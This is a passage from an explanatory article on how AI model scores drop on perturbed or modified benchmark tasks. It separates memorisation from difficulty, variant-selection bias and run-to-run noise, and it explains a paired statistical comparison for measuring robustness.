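| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |

All ten models lost accuracy on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from first to seventh on APEX-Agents. The smaller losses are harder to interpret because, with 25 tasks, each task counts for four points.

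Coding agents also do worse on altered tasks. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 programming tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of them. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the modified tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. The paper suggests that the drop comes from overfitting to the benchmark, but the modified tasks may simply be harder.

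Single examples can show much larger drops in accuracy. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists a competition problem on which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording, and another on which Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% after typos. Both examples illustrate successful perturbations, so they don't show how common such failures are.

### What can cause a drop?

Memorisation is only one possible cause. *CoEval* (2026) shows how to separate it from a difference in difficulty. The researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions and then tested it on 100 new ones:

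| | Public questions | New questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | about 10 points |
| After memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 points |

The new questions were harder for the model before it had memorised anything, so only about 16 of the 26 points are due to memorisation. The same subtraction would help with MaxxBench if someone tested models whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared.

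Memorisation plays some part in how models answer mathematics problems. Singh and colleagues found that models still gave the original problem's answer to some faulty variants whose numbers had been changed by mistake. But *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found no link between a model's exposure to language-understanding benchmarks and its robustness. It treats this as evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, though not as proof that the models hadn't seen the questions.

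The way researchers select variants can make the test harder. Singh and colleagues gave each variant to three other models. They kept every variant that some models got right and others got wrong, but kept those that all three got right or all three got wrong only if the wording was moderately similar to the original. This favours difficult problems, and with the strictest version of the filter the average relative loss rose to about 28%. Even a model that had memorised nothing could lose accuracy on a set chosen this way.

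Some variants are also flawed. In one of the paper's examples, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets and ended up with 1% of her money as change. She bought four fruit baskets at 25 cents each, and the question is how many vegetable baskets she bought at one dollar each. The intended answer appears to be 1,088, which is correct if she started with $1,100 and kept $11. But if she spent the whole $1,100 on baskets, as the problem literally says, the answer is 1,099.

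Control edits can isolate the cause of a drop in score. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) added three kinds of clause to GSM-Symbolic problems. Harmless filler without digits had no detectable effect, so extra length alone wasn't the problem. Filler with digits lowered scores by about 5 to 7 points, and a misleading clause lowered them by about 10.

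The effect of a perturbation also depends on the answer format. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions. A random word such as "banana" lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.3% when the model had to answer with a single token. When seven models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

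Answers can vary between runs even when the question stays the same. *MAWILE* (2026) measured this for Gemma 3 4B as a judge of other models' answers. On one data set, its verdict changed in 0.3% to 0.4% of cases when it judged the same item again, and in 13.8% to 16.0% after an edit that preserved the meaning, so randomness explains very few of the changes after edits. *Brittlebench* has no such repeated runs, and its largest drop in each group of edits is probably somewhat too large, because picking the worst of several noisy results tends to select ones that chance made worse.

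### Comparing each question with its own variant

A paired comparison uses both assessments. The evaluator draws fresh questions, makes a variant of each, and records whether the model gets each version right. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 originals correctly and 150 of the variants:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 146 | 14 |
| **Original wrong** | 4 | 36 |

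The estimated risk on the original questions is 20%. If the perturbation set contains just the original and its variant, the model passes only when it answers both correctly, so the estimated robust risk is 54/200 = 27%. The 7-point difference is the boundary error, which comes from the 14 questions that the model answered correctly in the original but not in the variant. Accuracy fell by only 5 points because the model also answered 4 questions correctly in the variant but not in the original.

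To find the uncertainty of that fall, let b be the number of broken answers, c the number of repaired ones and n the number of questions. The standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 2.1 points here, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 9 points. Someone who treated the originals and variants as unrelated samples would get a margin of 8.2 points instead of 4.1, and could not rule out that the edit had no effect. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. It still relies on the i.i.d. assumption, but only for the questions, since the two versions of each question are clearly not independent.

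A much less stable model could have the same accuracies. If the edit had made 30 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct, accuracy would again have fallen from 80% to 75%, but the robust risk would have been 35%. In one case, Tran found that replacing words with similar-looking ones left average accuracy almost unchanged, although about fifty answers changed for each model.

Golsefid's 4,473 tests come from only 100 problems, so the tests should be grouped by problem when calculating error bars, as several brain scans from one patient would be grouped together. Writing more variants shows more precisely how a model handles those 100 problems, but only new problems reduce the uncertainty about the rest of the population of problems.
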